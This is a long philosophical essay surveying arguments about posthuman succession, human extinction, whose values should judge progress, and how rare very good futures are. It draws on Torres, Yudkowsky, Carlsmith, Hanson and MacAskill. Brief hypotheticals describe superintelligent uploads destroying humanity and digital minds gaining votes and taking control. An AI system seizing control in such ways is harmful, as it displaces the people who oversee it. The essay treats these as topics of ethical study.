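Panickssery opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She doesn't argue that human flesh has special value. She wouldn't let anyone sterilize or kill her family to make room for smarter, kinder people. But she accepts very gradual improvement if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She compares this to our evolution from chimps (strictly, from ancestors we share with them). She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas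 for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet.

Successors could meet one of her two conditions, descent and endorsement, without meeting the other. Our ape ancestors never endorsed us, so if their evolution into humans was acceptable, it must be mostly because we descended from them. The llama story also includes sterilization, which would be objectionable whoever inherited the planet. If the chimps had freely stopped having young and left everything to the llamas, the story would be much less sinister. Some people would still regret it out of loyalty to the chimps, much as Cohen wanted to keep valuable things that already exist. One commenter replies that a hardwired preference need not deserve our support, since he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him and works hard to suppress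 it. He can imagine successors whom humans would love more than they love one another.

Panickssery also cares about the people in each intermediate generation. She might accept a very fast simulation of her family's future evolution, but only if each generation in it fully lived its life, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they could produce. This is a reason to care about how a future population comes about, even if every possible process would produce the same one.

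Even if posthumans descend from humans, the change could involve coercion. Another commenter suggests that most people, after reflection, might decide that deliberately having an unenhanced child is a form of child abuse. If they banned it, ordinary humans would die out.

### A duty to make way?

Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, shows how a concern for our descendants could lead to a duty to disappear. The argument goes roughly like this:

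1. People who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. This is a principle that Julian Savulescu defends.
2. Humanity is going to have descendants, since most people want it to continue.
3. So humanity should create the descendants with the best prospects, and these may be posthumans.
4. From an impartial point of view, it doesn't matter which species enjoys the welfare.
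5. So if posthumans would have much better lives, humanity should create them instead of more humans, even if humans die out as a result.

Rueda's Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity is the duty to aim for a substantially more valuable posthuman existence. Anyone who accepts it on strictly impartial grounds may have to regard human extinction as an obligation, not just an unusually generous sacrifice.

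The last step needs a further premise about space or resources. Suppose a human life is worth 1 unit and a posthuman life is worth 2. If there is room for only eight billion people, ever, then an all-posthuman world is worth 16 billion and an all-human world is worth 8 billion. But if posthumans can live elsewhere, keeping eight billion humans on Earth adds 8 billion units to the total. Savulescu's principle is about which child parents should have, and it doesn't imply that the parents should die to make room for that child.

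Rueda rejects the principle for other reasons. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably end up living side by side, perhaps with new hierarchies or violence. Earlier generations would bear heavy burdens for the sake of beings who might never exist, because something like an asteroid could wipe everyone out before the transition was complete. Posthumans might also not value the lives we had planned for them, and might even be dissatisfied enough to seek their own extinction in favour of "post-posthumans".

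The objections about refusal and cost are good reasons not to start such a programme, but they depend on the transition being difficult or uncertain. Most people would presumably think it wrong to sterilize humanity even if the transition went smoothly. A more basic objection is that existing people have claims that merely possible people don't. Some utilitarians would agree, because they think we have no duty to satisfy the preferences of beings who don't yet exist. But Rueda points out that the philosopher R. M. Hare thought possible happy people had an interest in existing, and on Hare's view the argument for making way is harder to reject.

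### Good and bad extinctions

The word "extinction" covers both a species evolving into another and a species being replaced by another. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres imagines that humans evolve over millions of years into *Gedanken experimentus*, a species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, even if nobody had died early. If an existential risk is defined as a risk of human extinction, this good outcome counts as a disaster. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

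Bostrom's 2002 definition avoids this problem because it is about intelligent life originating on Earth, not about our species. But Torres thinks it has the opposite problem. Suppose the first uploaded mind comes from a religious extremist, and its copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. Under Bostrom's definition, the murder of everyone on Earth would not count as an existential disaster, because intelligent life would have survived and, at least if "potential" means technology and growth, fulfilled its potential.

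Torres tentatively suggests defining the risk in terms of the present population or any future population that we care about. This definition gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but people who care about different populations will classify the same event differently. Someone who cares about happy superintelligences as much as about her own grandchildren may not call the extremist's victory an existential disaster, though she could still call it mass murder.

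By 2026 Torres was much more worried about people who welcome such changes. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term "AI successionism" hides a wider wish in Silicon Valley for posthumans to displace our species. Torres says many people who reject AI successors still want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres cites Sam Altman's view that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and Dario Amodei's remark that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

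Torres distinguishes the "coexistence view", that posthumans should live alongside humans, from the "replacement view", that they should take our place. Someone can accept the first without the second, but Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible because, once posthumans ran the world, we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted.

Torres is right that someone can oppose AI successors and still want *Homo sapiens* to end. But the remarks by Altman and Amodei are about people becoming posthuman, and neither man says there that those who decline should disappear. Someone who mistakenly expects coexistence to work doesn't thereby want humans to die out. Humans wouldn't necessarily die out if they became useless, either. Societies support many people who produce nothing, out of affection or respect for their rights, and posthumans with humane values might do the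 same for us. Torres's argument is strongest as a warning that humans would depend on the goodwill of those in charge.

### What surveys reveal

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought human extinction within 100 years would be bad, while fewer than 10% thought it would be good. But most participants assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would think of a peaceful succession.

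Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, distinguished people's concern about losing the future from their concern about the deaths. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who ranked these in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. This rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them, and to 77% when survival would lead to a utopia. In an American sample, sterilization had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but utopia again had a large effect.

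Many people care about losing a wonderful future, but the study's participants considered a human utopia and read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. They might have answered differently if equally happy successors had preserved that culture.

Other polls suggest that such successors would be unpopular. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 69% of American adults supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans that found little enthusiasm for Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. But this evidence is indirect. People may oppose sentient AI because they fear it or don't want it to suffer, and they may dislike an AI utopia even if humans survive in it. A direct test would ask people to compare a good future for humans with a better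 one for their successors, and would vary whether those successors were descendants, former humans or machines.

### What would settle the question?

Evidence could partly settle whether humans would be improved or replaced. Doctors could study whether people who accept modest enhancements keep their memories, characters and marriages, and societies could find out whether enhanced and unenhanced people can live together under the same laws. Biologists couldn't settle the question by declaring posthumans a new species, because a family line can continue unbroken across a boundary that taxonomists draw later. Nor would proof that posthumans had much better lives settle it, since those lives might not be ours. Even if most people voted for replacement, those who voted against it could reasonably object to being sterilized.

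Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether creating a happy new being can make up for losing an existing one. A strict totalist thinks it can, and cares about the route to a posthuman future only for its effects on total welfare. Someone who thinks it can't has a reason to prefer transformation, or descent that people freely choose. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

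## By whose values a transformation counts as progress

People who agree about who would survive a transformation can still disagree about whether it would be progress, because it may change the values they use to judge it. Two cases show the difficulty:

- Abolition: in 1800, the law in much of the United States lets some people own others. By 2000 slavery is illegal, and nearly everyone thinks this is an enormous improvement.
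- Servitude: a future government uses drugs and schooling to make most people enjoy serving a small ruling class. Two centuries later nearly everyone, including the servants, thinks this is an enormous improvement. They pity their ancestors, who had to make so many decisions for themselves.

If later approval were enough to make a change good, both changes would be progress. Anyone who thinks that only abolition was progress needs a different test. There are four main standards to consider:

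- the values we have now;
- the values we would have after ideal reflection;
- the values of those who come after us;
- value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Judging by the values we have now

The puzzle already arises in ordinary life. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, on a Cardiff University blog, gives the example of someone whose present values favour staying childless but who, as a parent, would be glad to have had a child. Blackford thinks it plausible that we have no alternative to acting on our present values. We need a reason to adopt any other standard, and that reason has to appeal to something we already care about.

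The servitude programme is a disaster by our present values. But those values don't rule out every change in values. Blackford points out that many people value being open to new experiences, even ones that will change what they care about, and he doubts that people everywhere want their values to stay the same. A posthuman future is progress by our present values if it contains more of what we care about, such as health, understanding and friendship.

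The worst case is that our values are badly wrong and we use technology to make them permanent. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery. Interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists, who might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos.

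Whether a transformation counts as progress also depends on whose present values we count. Enslaved people were part of America in 1800, and they already wanted freedom. Abolition looks much worse if we count only the values of those in power than if we count everyone's. But counting everyone's values still leaves open how to weigh a slave's wish to be free against an owner's wish to keep slaves.

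### What we would want after ideal reflection

People can be mistaken about what they want. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. Moral mistakes may be similar. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, describes a traditional view on which we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he would come to agree. On this view, Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented abolition.

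In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) borrows a precise version of this idea from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value for a person exactly when they would want to want it if they knew it fully and thought about it as clearly as they could. The phrase "want to want" matters because a heroin addict may want heroin very much but wish he didn't.

Bostrom uses the theory to argue that some posthuman values may already be ours. We may be unable to appreciate them because we lack the necessary senses or intelligence, as someone who has never heard music can't appreciate a symphony. But they could still be our values because of dispositions we have now. If so, exploring posthuman life wouldn't require us to give up our values, or to favour posthumans over humans.

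Whether the theory condemns servitude depends on whose dispositions count. On reflection, the servants might want to want more servitude, since the government could have altered how they reflect as well as what they enjoy. Bostrom avoids this problem by referring to our current dispositions. But perhaps nobody can be perfectly acquainted with contented servitude without having a servant's brain, and such a person is no longer an independent judge. Agar's posthumans who love the smell of dog excrement raise the same problem.

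Yudkowsky applies ideal reflection to humanity as a whole. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should carry out our "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would start from the people alive now and act only to the extent that most of them would end up wanting the same things. Yudkowsky names three difficulties with working out what someone would want:

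- Spread: the answer is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on choices the person hasn't made yet.
- Muddle: the person's wishes conflict. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance: it would be hard to explain the answer to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should be readier to treat our distant wishes as warnings than to act on them. If our far-future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with it, but it should probably stop us from destroying any. Similarly, a strong, clear objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. A plan to make people enjoy servitude would then need very wide support, and a determined minority could block it. But before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had started to doubt that these rules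 belonged in the AI's starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to replace that procedure with a better one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wants people to do the reflecting themselves. In what he calls the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from existential risk, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Nobody would have to predict where the reflection would lead. But people would go on competing, dying and bringing up children in the meantime, so their values might change for reasons that had nothing to do with good arguments. If the servitude programme began halfway through, everyone might be praising the programme by the end.

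Appeals to ideal reflection are also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be doing what Fred really wants while Fred protests. The government in the servitude case could tell its critics that they would support the programme if they understood it better, and it may even sincerely believe this.

The conclusions of ideal reflection might also look monstrous to us even if they were right. Yudkowsky thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good that future is. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But a Last Judge from 1800 might have stopped abolition, and someone tolerant enough to approve every strange future might approve servitude too.

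### Letting our successors judge

Our successors will know much more than we do about their world, and they will have to live in it. We would resent it if people from 1800 could veto our way of life, so perhaps we shouldn't want a veto over how our successors live. Hanson similarly asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like themselves.

Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad the process that created them didn't give them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. By their standard, creating a universe full of torture would be progress.

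If we judged the future by our successors' values, the sufficiency claim would be almost true. Any posthuman future would count as good unless its inhabitants disliked it, and rulers could use sufficiently effective drugs to prevent them from disliking it.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the IEET, explains how people can come to approve of a radical change without drugs. They tend to want the sort of world they think most likely, because this makes them feel secure. Whether they regard the change as a success then depends largely on whether they, or perhaps the next generation, have adopted values that support it. Fuller adds that those who don't survive the transition, or whose values formed before it, might disagree. Judging the change only by our successors' opinions would leave these people out.

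### Preferences that adapt

Fuller's explanation draws on the idea of an adaptive preference, one that someone forms in response to the options available, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, says that people typically form such preferences by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, uses the term for cases in which people perpetuate or content themselves with their own oppression and deprivation.

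In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women just had to put up with it. After leaving, she developed firm views about her bodily integrity, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

We have good reason to trust Vasanti's later view, because she has experienced both lives and changed her mind as her options grew. A later view isn't always more trustworthy. If she had stayed and gradually learned to enjoy the abuse, we wouldn't take that as evidence that it was good for her. The servants' grandchildren have known only one life, and the government has shaped their tastes so that they won't want another. But their case is harder than hers, because she always knew that the abuse hurt, while the servants really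 enjoy serving.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster thinks they aren't autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees, but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why. On this view, the servants' approval counts for little because of how they came to have it. Khader worries that focusing on autonomy encourages outsiders to dismiss what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining adaptive preferences in terms of well-being instead. The servants' approval would then be suspect because servitude is bad for them, but showing this requires an account of well-being that doesn't depend only on what they like.

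Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A footballer who loses a leg and comes to love chess needn't be fooling herself, and posthumans who learn to love the lives available to them might be no more mistaken. Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), thinks the focus on adaptation is a mistake. The servitude case partly supports him, because if servitude is bad for people who learn to like it, it is presumably also bad for someone who has always liked it.

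Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that an adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and good from another. A woman's love of serving might be bad from the point of view of her earlier, free self but good from that of the servant she has become. She would then have a strong reason to refuse, beforehand, a treatment that would make her love serving, but the case for reversing it years later would be less clear.

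### Value that depends on nobody's attitudes

The simplest explanation of why servitude is bad is that it would be bad whatever anyone thought of it. Slavery would have been wrong even if everyone in 1800, including the slaves, had approved of it. If moral realism is correct, whole societies can be mistaken about morality, and progress means getting closer to the moral truth. Posthumans might make more progress than we can if they were better at discovering moral truths and cared about acting on them.

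If some truths about value hold regardless of what we want, the worst case is that they require a future nobody wants. Blackford discusses Ted Chu, who argues in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) that humanity should create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward throughout the universe. Chu thinks peace, prosperity and happiness are worth pursuing only as far as they serve this larger purpose. Blackford asks why anyone who doesn't already care about cosmic evolution should adopt this goal. He doubts it even makes sense to say that a goal has authority over us regardless of what we want.

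Moral realists can disagree with Chu and say that freedom and happiness are objectively good, but they still have to work out which goals are objectively valuable. The servants' philosophers might claim to have discovered that obedience is objectively valuable. We can't check this by comparing their society directly with the moral facts. We can only examine the arguments as carefully as possible, which brings us back to ideal reflection. There might be moral truths that even ideal reflection couldn't reveal, but they couldn't help anyone choose a future.

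### Progress without a destination

Perhaps we can recognize progress without knowing where it should lead. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that we make moral progress by solving problems rather than by approaching a fixed goal. Engineers can improve cars by making them safer and less polluting, even if there is no perfect car. Abolition was progress because it dealt with an appalling problem, and people could see that without knowing what an ideal society would look like.

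Judging progress by the problems we solve is an attractive way to think about posthuman futures, because we know much more about present problems than about distant utopias. Curing dementia would be progress even if it led to nothing grander. This view also gives us reason to doubt the claim that becoming posthuman is necessary, since we could keep solving problems for a long time as humans, though some problems might have no merely human solution.

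But the government could say that it was solving problems too. Before its programme, many servants were miserable and rebellious, and now none complain. Enough morphine could stop a patient with appendicitis from complaining, but his appendix might still burst. So Kitcher needs a way to tell whether a problem has gone away or people have merely stopped noticing it. He asks what people would agree on in a well-informed conversation that included everyone affected and in which they tried to understand one another's lives. The participants would have condemned slavery, because the slaves would have been among them. They would also condemn the servitude programme if its future victims took part before it started. If only the victims' contented grandchildren took part, the result would be less certain.

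In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe several kinds of moral progress rather than reducing it to a single formula. One kind is recognizing the moral status of people whom a society had excluded. They argue that human nature doesn't prevent such progress, but that the progress depends on conditions, because people are more likely to exclude outsiders when they feel threatened by disease, scarcity or attack. Better values could therefore disappear in the long-term future if conditions became harsher, even if nobody's genes changed.

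In *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, Buchanan and Powell discuss another kind of progress, getting rid of surplus moral constraints. People may go on feeling guilty about something harmless long after the law and their neighbours have stopped punishing it. Losing that guilt makes them freer. But the government might say that its citizens' objections to servitude were also a surplus constraint, and that the citizens felt much better without them. Buchanan and Powell can reply that losing a surplus constraint is valuable because it increases liberty, which servitude takes away. This is a good reply, but it assumes that liberty is valuable, which the servants no longer believe.

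### Hanson on changing values

In *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson (2014) expects disagreements between generations to get worse. If people live longer, more generations will be alive at once, and the oldest and youngest will have less in common. Faster economic and social change will probably make values change faster too. He is less sure that advertising, schools or direct changes to the brain will make people's values easier to alter. All three trends could be extreme in a posthuman society, where a woman of 900 might find most of her fellow citizens as strange as a medieval peasant would find us.

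Some futurists want to stop this process, but Hanson compares their hopes for a controlling superintelligence to the twentieth century's enthusiasm for totalitarian states. He thinks we can't yet coordinate well enough to control changes in values usefully, and even if we could, he isn't sure the benefits would outweigh the substantial drawbacks.

Carlsmith sets out a broader argument that he finds in Hanson's work:

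1. Human values have changed dramatically, mostly because of competition, chance, and economic and technological change rather than rational reflection.
2. This will continue even if nobody builds advanced AI.
3. So our human descendants will eventually have values very different from ours.
4. So it is arbitrary to fear AIs with strange values much more than future humans with strange values.

Hanson also expects AIs to be fairly similar to us, because people will design them to fill roles in human society. Carlsmith thinks Hanson underestimates how different AIs might be, and suspects that he overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by our values if they could reflect on them. But suppose Hanson is right about our descendants, and their world would be worthless by our values even after we had reflected and understood it fully. Carlsmith says this would give us a reason to influence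 their values more, not to relax about AI.

This reply is convincing. If the Greeks would have hated our world even on reflection, our happiness with it doesn't show that they should have welcomed it. Influencing what future people value isn't always brainwashing, either. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If someone diverts it to a button that will instead create Bill, who cares about moral duties, nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never exists. Still, Carlsmith admits that trying to control future values makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks this discomfort is worth taking seriously.

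Some influence is unavoidable, since every generation brings up the next. Rini (2015), in a guest post on the blog The Splintered Mind, describes a view on which we obviously should help our descendants to be more caring and virtuous if we can. Some moral projects, such as ending racism, take more than one generation, so they will fail if our descendants lose interest. The government in the servitude case could say the same about its own project, so this argument is only as good as the values people want to pass on.

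Hanson has since become more worried about changing values. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he argued that cultures used to compete more, and that this competition mattered more than changes within each culture. Now that there are far fewer cultures, and less war and famine, he thinks values can drift in harmful directions without anything to correct them. But competition between cultures selects for whatever helps a culture survive and spread. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and an empire of hard-working, contented servants might outcompete a freer society. The drift that worries Hanson could therefore be moral progress, which more competition between cultures could prevent.

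### Can the process separate progress from drift?

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) suggests a way to test whether values change at random. He imagines scoring cultures from −1 to +1 on 26 values, such as racial equality and sexual purity. If values change at random, no score should be especially hard to leave, and trends should go in both directions. If societies gradually improve, they should tend to move towards certain scores and stay near them. But a government that made everyone love servitude would also produce a clear trend and a score that was hard to leave, so the test could show that values don't change at random without showing that they change for the better.

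A more promising idea is to look at how people's values changed. Perhaps a change is progress if the people who went through it were informed, were not coerced, and could have turned back. Vasanti's change of mind seems to pass this test, but the servitude programme fails it, at least if the government gives people drugs without their consent and punishes anyone who stops taking them.

But abolition doesn't clearly pass. In the United States it took a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the government forced slaveholders to free their slaves. One reply is that the law forced people to change their behaviour, not their values. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, makes a similar distinction when she says that someone who obeys at gunpoint hasn't changed values. She also distinguishes replacing a value from adding or refining one. Many Americans who already believed in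 equality could come to oppose slavery by applying that belief consistently, which would be refinement. But the slaveholders' great-grandchildren mostly oppose slavery because they grew up in a society that condemned it. They didn't choose their upbringing, any more than the servants' grandchildren did.

Every child's upbringing shapes its values before it can consent, so the test can't require consent from the start. It could require an upbringing that leaves people able to question what they have learned. A child who learns that slavery is wrong can read the old arguments for it and see where they fail, while the servitude programme works only if people don't examine it too closely. The test can therefore distinguish the two, though it requires a judgement about which kinds of questioning are reasonable.

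Whether people can still recognize and correct a mistake also matters more than whether they can turn back. We don't want a society to be able to restore slavery easily. And if the government kept an antidote in every pharmacy, the programme would technically be reversible, but nobody would ask for the antidote. A society could improve its chances of recognizing and correcting a mistake by letting some people stay as they were, so that somebody could compare the two ways of life and object.

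A commenter on *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* separates the worry about irreversible changes from the worry about losing influence. People who put off irreversible changes may lose influence to others who don't, so the two worries can call for different actions.

The process test also misjudges some cases. Suppose someone had secretly given every slaveholder in 1800 a drug that made them compassionate enough to free their slaves. This would have failed the test, because the slaveholders weren't informed or able to refuse, but the result would have been far better than another 65 years of slavery. Or suppose that well-informed adults in a free society decide, after years of discussion, that they would be happier as servants. Each takes a pill, knowing what it does, and nobody takes the available antidote. This change passes the test, so anyone who thinks their lives have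 got worse needs a reason that doesn't depend on how the change came about.

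## How rare very good futures are, and whether anyone would steer toward them

A society could choose every change freely, be delighted with the results, and still miss most of the value it could have achieved. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that we should expect something like this even if humanity survives. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. If they are right, the best human society most of us can imagine may have only a small fraction of the attainable value. That would support the necessity claim, but most posthuman societies would fall short too.

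### Measuring a future by gambles

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill define three kinds of future:

- A best feasible future is one that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go.
- A eutopia has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A mostly-great future has at least 50% of that value.

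They give a best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. They use "extinction" to mean that no humans are left and no morally valuable successor has replaced them, so a world of happy posthumans needn't have a value of 0.

Gambles determine the values between 0, for near-term extinction, and 1, for a best feasible future. If a guaranteed future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of near-term extinction, its value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. So anyone who says a future is less than half as good as the best must prefer a coin flip between the best and extinction to having that future for certain. A future's value need not be proportional to the number of happy people in it. Someone who thinks the second trillion happy lives add less than the first trillion will give a world with two trillion happy people less than twice the value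 of a world with one trillion.

This method works only for moral views that can rank any two gambles consistently, and some reasonable views can't. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may also have no average value if there are small chances of sufficiently enormous gains and losses. People who add up value impartially and compare options only by their averages would then have to say that no real-world option is ever better than another. The future would still have a 99.99th percentile, so we could still talk about a best feasible future.

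### Would anyone notice the mistake?

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of the common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. It seems strange to say we should risk extinction on a coin flip for a better future rather than accept this one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

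They defend it by pointing out that an abundant society could make a terrible mistake without making anybody discontented. For example:

- It might stay small when it could have filled whole galaxies with happy people. Those who never exist can't complain.
- It might treat digital minds as property, so that they live much worse lives than they could have. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
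- It might build machines that feel nothing but bliss, when knowledge and friendship also matter. Or its people might live rich, striving lives when only pleasure matters.
- It might let whoever gets there first claim other star systems, and so leave almost everything to a few greedy people.
- It might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

For many of these decisions, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. For instance, some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which a totalist would regard as an almost complete waste.

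The examples show only that such mistakes are possible, but the historical evidence is more worrying. Since people began farming, most have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which often even the victims didn't see as wrong. People with very different outlooks also think a moral catastrophe is happening now. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and defenders of animals point to the tens of billions of animals on factory farms.

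A society can do serious wrong without knowing it, but wealth might still end some of these wrongs. Cheap cultured meat could end factory farming even if people cared no more about animals than they do today. The record so far isn't encouraging, because factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and grew as the world got richer. If rich societies began to give up profitable cruelties without pressure from the victims, that would be evidence that abundance helps.

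### Value as a product of factors

Yudkowsky argued that losing a single value could ruin the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model in which this would be true. In it, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as the size of the population, the treatment of digital minds and the variety of lives, each scored between 0 and 1.

| Scores on six factors | Average | Product |
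|---|---|---|
| All six at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| All six at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Five at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A society that does very well on every factor is only just mostly-great, and one that scores 0.1 on any factor can't score more than 0.1 overall. Forethought illustrates this with five factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48.

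Some things do combine by multiplication. If a world has ten times as many people and each life is half as good, its total welfare is five times as great. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that someone with good health, friends and money may still have a fairly poor life because of severe depression. The example is persuasive because depression spoils a person's enjoyment of everything else. It's less obvious that an unfair division of distant galaxies would spoil friendships on Earth. Psychologists could test how people's values combine by asking them to compare societies that differ in two ways at once. If the loss of freedom made happiness count for less, that would support multiplying values rather than adding them, at least as a description of what people value.

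Another assumption of the model is that a society's scores on different factors are independent. Suppose each of six factors has an equal chance of being 1 or 0.1. If they vary independently, the expected value of their product is 0.55 to the sixth power, or about 0.03. If they all go well or badly together, it is about 0.5. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise enough to divide up space fairly, so the second case may be closer to the truth. Historians could look for evidence by checking whether societies that corrected one great wrong were quicker to correct others.

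The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the future would be hard to improve if its value were extremely fragile. If that value were the product of six factors, each at 0.1, the future would be worth a millionth of the best one, and perfecting one factor would raise this only to a hundred-thousandth. He thinks much more is at stake if people would get most things right by default, through better reasoning and bargaining, unless something like a capricious permanent dictatorship stopped them. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He sees little hope if there are a hundred, but if there are five, people might get four right and need help with the last.

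### Why most moral theories are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures would be mostly-great on that view, and "easygoing" if many would. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy, whether or not there is a limit to how much value a world can contain.

If value has no upper limit, then on the most plausible views it is proportional to the resources that people use well. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, a civilization would also have to choose almost exactly the right uses to achieve most of that value. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second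 most intense. This is only slight evidence that the best experiences are far better than others, because intensity isn't the same as value and people may misremember. A better understanding of how brains produce pleasure could show whether much greater experiences are possible.

A limit on value seems to make a mostly-great future easier to reach, because a modest civilization might already get close to the limit. Whether it does depends on what the limit applies to:

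- *The whole universe.* If there are vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a range, the curve that relates resources to value is almost straight, as a football pitch looks flat although the Earth is round. In practice, the view is then as fussy as one without a limit.
- *Humanity's goods and bads, counted separately.* Suppose one happy star system takes us halfway to the upper limit, and one miserable star system takes us halfway to an equally distant lower limit. A civilization with 10²² stars, only one of them miserable, scores almost 1 for its goods and −0.5 for its bads. It isn't mostly-great, although nearly everyone in it is happy.
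- *Humanity's goods minus its bads.* One miserable star system then makes almost no difference, so this view really is easygoing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this last view has serious problems. If the happiness in some galaxies exactly balanced the suffering in a million others, the total value would be zero, and adding a single star system with a common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly-great. The view can also favour extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a wonderful one.

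This is the weakest part of their argument. They show that easygoing views have strange implications, but so do fussy ones. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia within our solar system. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than they are in any theory about how to add up goods and bads. There are also more kinds of fussy theory than easygoing theory, but that doesn't make a fussy one more likely to be true. And there may be better easygoing theories. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed one that, in its simplest form, multiplies average welfare by a function of population that gradually levels off. One more happy star system would hardly change the average, so it couldn't make a decisive difference to the future's value. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks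 the view would still probably favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad a future can be.

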